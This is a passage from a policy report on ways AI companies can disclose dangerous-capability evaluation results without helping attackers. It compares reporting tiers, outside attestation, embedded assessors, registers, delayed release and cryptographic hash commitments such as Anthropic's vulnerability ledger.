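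The drawback is that readers can't check the work, so a mistaken result may go uncorrected for longer. Even publishing a range can be an attention hazard if attackers learn from it that a particular model is worth trying.

### Reporting tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* sorts information from biological evaluations into three tiers:

1. Public: the research question, general methods, participants' backgrounds, main findings and limitations, along with an example question.
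2. Trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers: detailed threat scenarios, methods and analysis.
3. Private: training data, private test sets and specific weaknesses in a model.

With common tiers, companies don't each have to invent their own rules, and their reports are easier to compare. The tiers also let specialists discuss details that would be dangerous to make public.

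Tiered disclosure skews the public record when the tier depends on the result, because researchers then disclose less as the danger rises. The main findings are normally public, but a finding that confirms a specific new threat may not be. If a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may publish little more than an overall risk level.

A company could avoid most of the distortion by promising, before the test, to publish the main result in some form, whatever it is. The amount of detail could still vary. Some experts consulted by the Frontier Model Forum want companies to disclose more when they claim a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check such claims and the details are less likely to help an attacker. Readers would then learn to treat a brief report as a warning, but this does no harm if the main result is already public.

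### Outside attestation

An outside reviewer can read the withheld material and say whether it changes the conclusion. Under its published rules, SecureBio withholds hazardous material from its public reports and says whether the omissions materially affect its conclusions. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information, but they can't have a result removed because it is unfavourable.

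This helps readers trust a conclusion without seeing all the evidence. Calling a redaction material is less useful if the reviewer doesn't say whether the missing text would make the risk look higher or lower. Adding this would take one sentence and rarely help an attacker.

Attestation takes reviewers' time, and readers have to trust the reviewers. SecureBio sometimes accepts money from companies to cover the cost of an assessment. It discloses this funding and never accepts it on terms that depend on the findings. It also decides which results are suitable for a public report, so a reviewer's caution could keep alarming findings out of the report even after the company has allowed them.

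### Assessors inside companies

Most outside evaluators test a model over the internet. Charnock and colleagues recommend placing them inside the company, with roughly the access of an employee who does similar work. They could then question staff, inspect monitoring systems and check staff's answers against the records. This could expose problems that a review of company documents can't, because the company missed them or never wrote them down.

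The public benefit depends on what the assessors may publish. Charnock and colleagues describe four degrees of disclosure:

| What the public receives | What readers gain | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing directly | Readers don't know that a review took place |
| A statement that a review took place | A count of reviews | Some readers may mistake it for a clean result |
| A summary report | The main findings and the limits of the review | Readers can't examine the evidence |
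| A detailed report | The findings, evidence and reasoning | More work, and more risk of exposing secrets |

They recommend detailed reports at least every quarter, which the company would have only a narrow right to redact. As a compromise, an agreement could let a company block publication of the findings but not the announcement that a review took place. Readers would then know how many reviews had unpublished findings, much as they can see which trials on a register are unpublished.

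Reviews by invitation can bias the public record even if every review is accurate and complete. Charnock and colleagues note that companies may be more willing to invite assessors when they expect a good result. If so, the published reviews would make companies look safer than they are. Giving assessors permanent access or holding reviews on a fixed schedule would prevent this.

The arrangement burdens companies, which have to supervise visitors and risk exposing trade secrets. Documents they share with assessors may also become evidence in a lawsuit. Assessors who stay for years may grow too friendly with the staff, so Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating them, as regulators do with the inspectors stationed at US nuclear plants.

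Two early attempts were short. METR placed one person at Anthropic for three weeks in March 2026. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not question the model involved, and OpenAI could redact almost any non-public information from their report. The chief executives of both companies have since promised more access, and Anthropic's chief executive has committed to an ongoing arrangement.

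### Advance registers

A register would list evaluations before anyone knew the results. Each entry could name the danger, the type of test, the planned number of participants and when the company expects to report. Outsiders could see which entries have no result, so a register would address both unpublished null results and withheld alarming ones. Researchers have already learned a lot from registers of drug trials and social science experiments.

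A register also allows an audit by sample. Suppose a register has 100 entries without a published result. A trusted reviewer picks 20 of them at random, reads the private results and reports only how many were alarming, without revealing anything about any single test. If none were, the share of alarming results among all 100 is probably below about 14%.

AI companies would find registration harder than drug companies do. They run many cheap automated tests, often on models they have not announced, and an entry could reveal a product or an unfamiliar danger. A company could also run a test privately and register it only if it liked the result. A workable rule might cover every uplift trial and every evaluation a company uses to decide whether to release a model. A regulator could keep sensitive entries confidential and publish the total number of entries.

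### Delayed release

Some information is dangerous only for a while. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that companies could share a model's specific weaknesses more widely once they have fixed them, or after a set period such as 12 months. Delayed publication fills gaps in the historical record and lets people check old forecasts, but it does little for anyone who needs to know the current risk.

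The AI Security Institute estimates that AI's cyber capabilities double every 4.7 months. At that rate, they would grow almost sixfold in a year, so a result released after a year would badly understate what the newest models can do. A company can reduce this problem by publishing the main result immediately and delaying only the details. It should also set the release date in advance, because otherwise it can keep finding reasons to wait.

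### Cryptographic commitments

A company can prove that it wrote something down by a certain date without revealing what it wrote. It does this with a hash function, which calculates a short string of characters, called a hash, from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one.

1. The company writes its result in a file and adds a long random string.
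2. It calculates the hash of the file and publishes only the hash.
3. Later, it publishes the file, including the random string.
4. Anyone can calculate the file's hash and check that it matches the published one.

Nobody can feasibly recover the file from its hash or create a different file with the same hash. The random string in the file prevents guessing. If the file contained only a whole-number score from 0 to 100, an outsider could instantly hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched.

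Anthropic used cryptographic commitments when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that over 99% of the software flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. They instead published hashes of files describing some of the flaws and the attacks that exploit them, and promised to release each file within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers.

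Until then, a hash is weak evidence. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that it proves nothing about a file's contents, and that the files could even be empty. But it does stop a company from changing its account later.

Anthropic (2026) has since made this practice routine, and by 2 November its public ledger held 7,349 hashes. Each entry starts with a hash and a date. Anthropic adds the flaw's severity once it has reported the flaw, and the name of the software when the disclosure period ends. If Anthropic withdraws an entry, the hash stays in the ledger with a note, so readers can count the withdrawals.

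The dates in the ledger come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or published the hash. An independent archive that saved each new hash would give better proof of timing. The ledger also covers only flaws that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, but Anthropic's models had found 37,966 candidates by the same date, some of them false alarms.

Companies could use the same method for dangerous-capability evaluations, but they would also need a register. Without one, a company could commit to two files, one recording no uplift from a model and the other recording 40 points, then reveal whichever suited it. Allowing only one hash per registered evaluation would prevent this. If a result never became safe to publish, the company could show the file to a reviewer, who would check it against the hash to confirm that nobody had altered it.

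### Which remedies companies have tried

| Remedy | Use so far |
|---|---|
| Effect size without the method | Several biology trials and outside assessments |
| Reporting tiers | An industry proposal, which leading system cards follow only in part |
| Outside attestation | Reviews by METR and SecureBio, mostly at a company's invitation |
| Assessors inside companies | Two short visits, with longer access promised |
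| Advance register | No known public register covering several AI companies |
| Delayed release | Routine for software flaws |
| Cryptographic commitments | Thousands for software flaws, none known for biological or chemical results |

Companies have gone furthest in reporting software flaws, partly because a patch removes most of the danger and gives them an obvious time to publish. Biological results have no equivalent of a patch, so somebody has to decide in advance what to publish and when.
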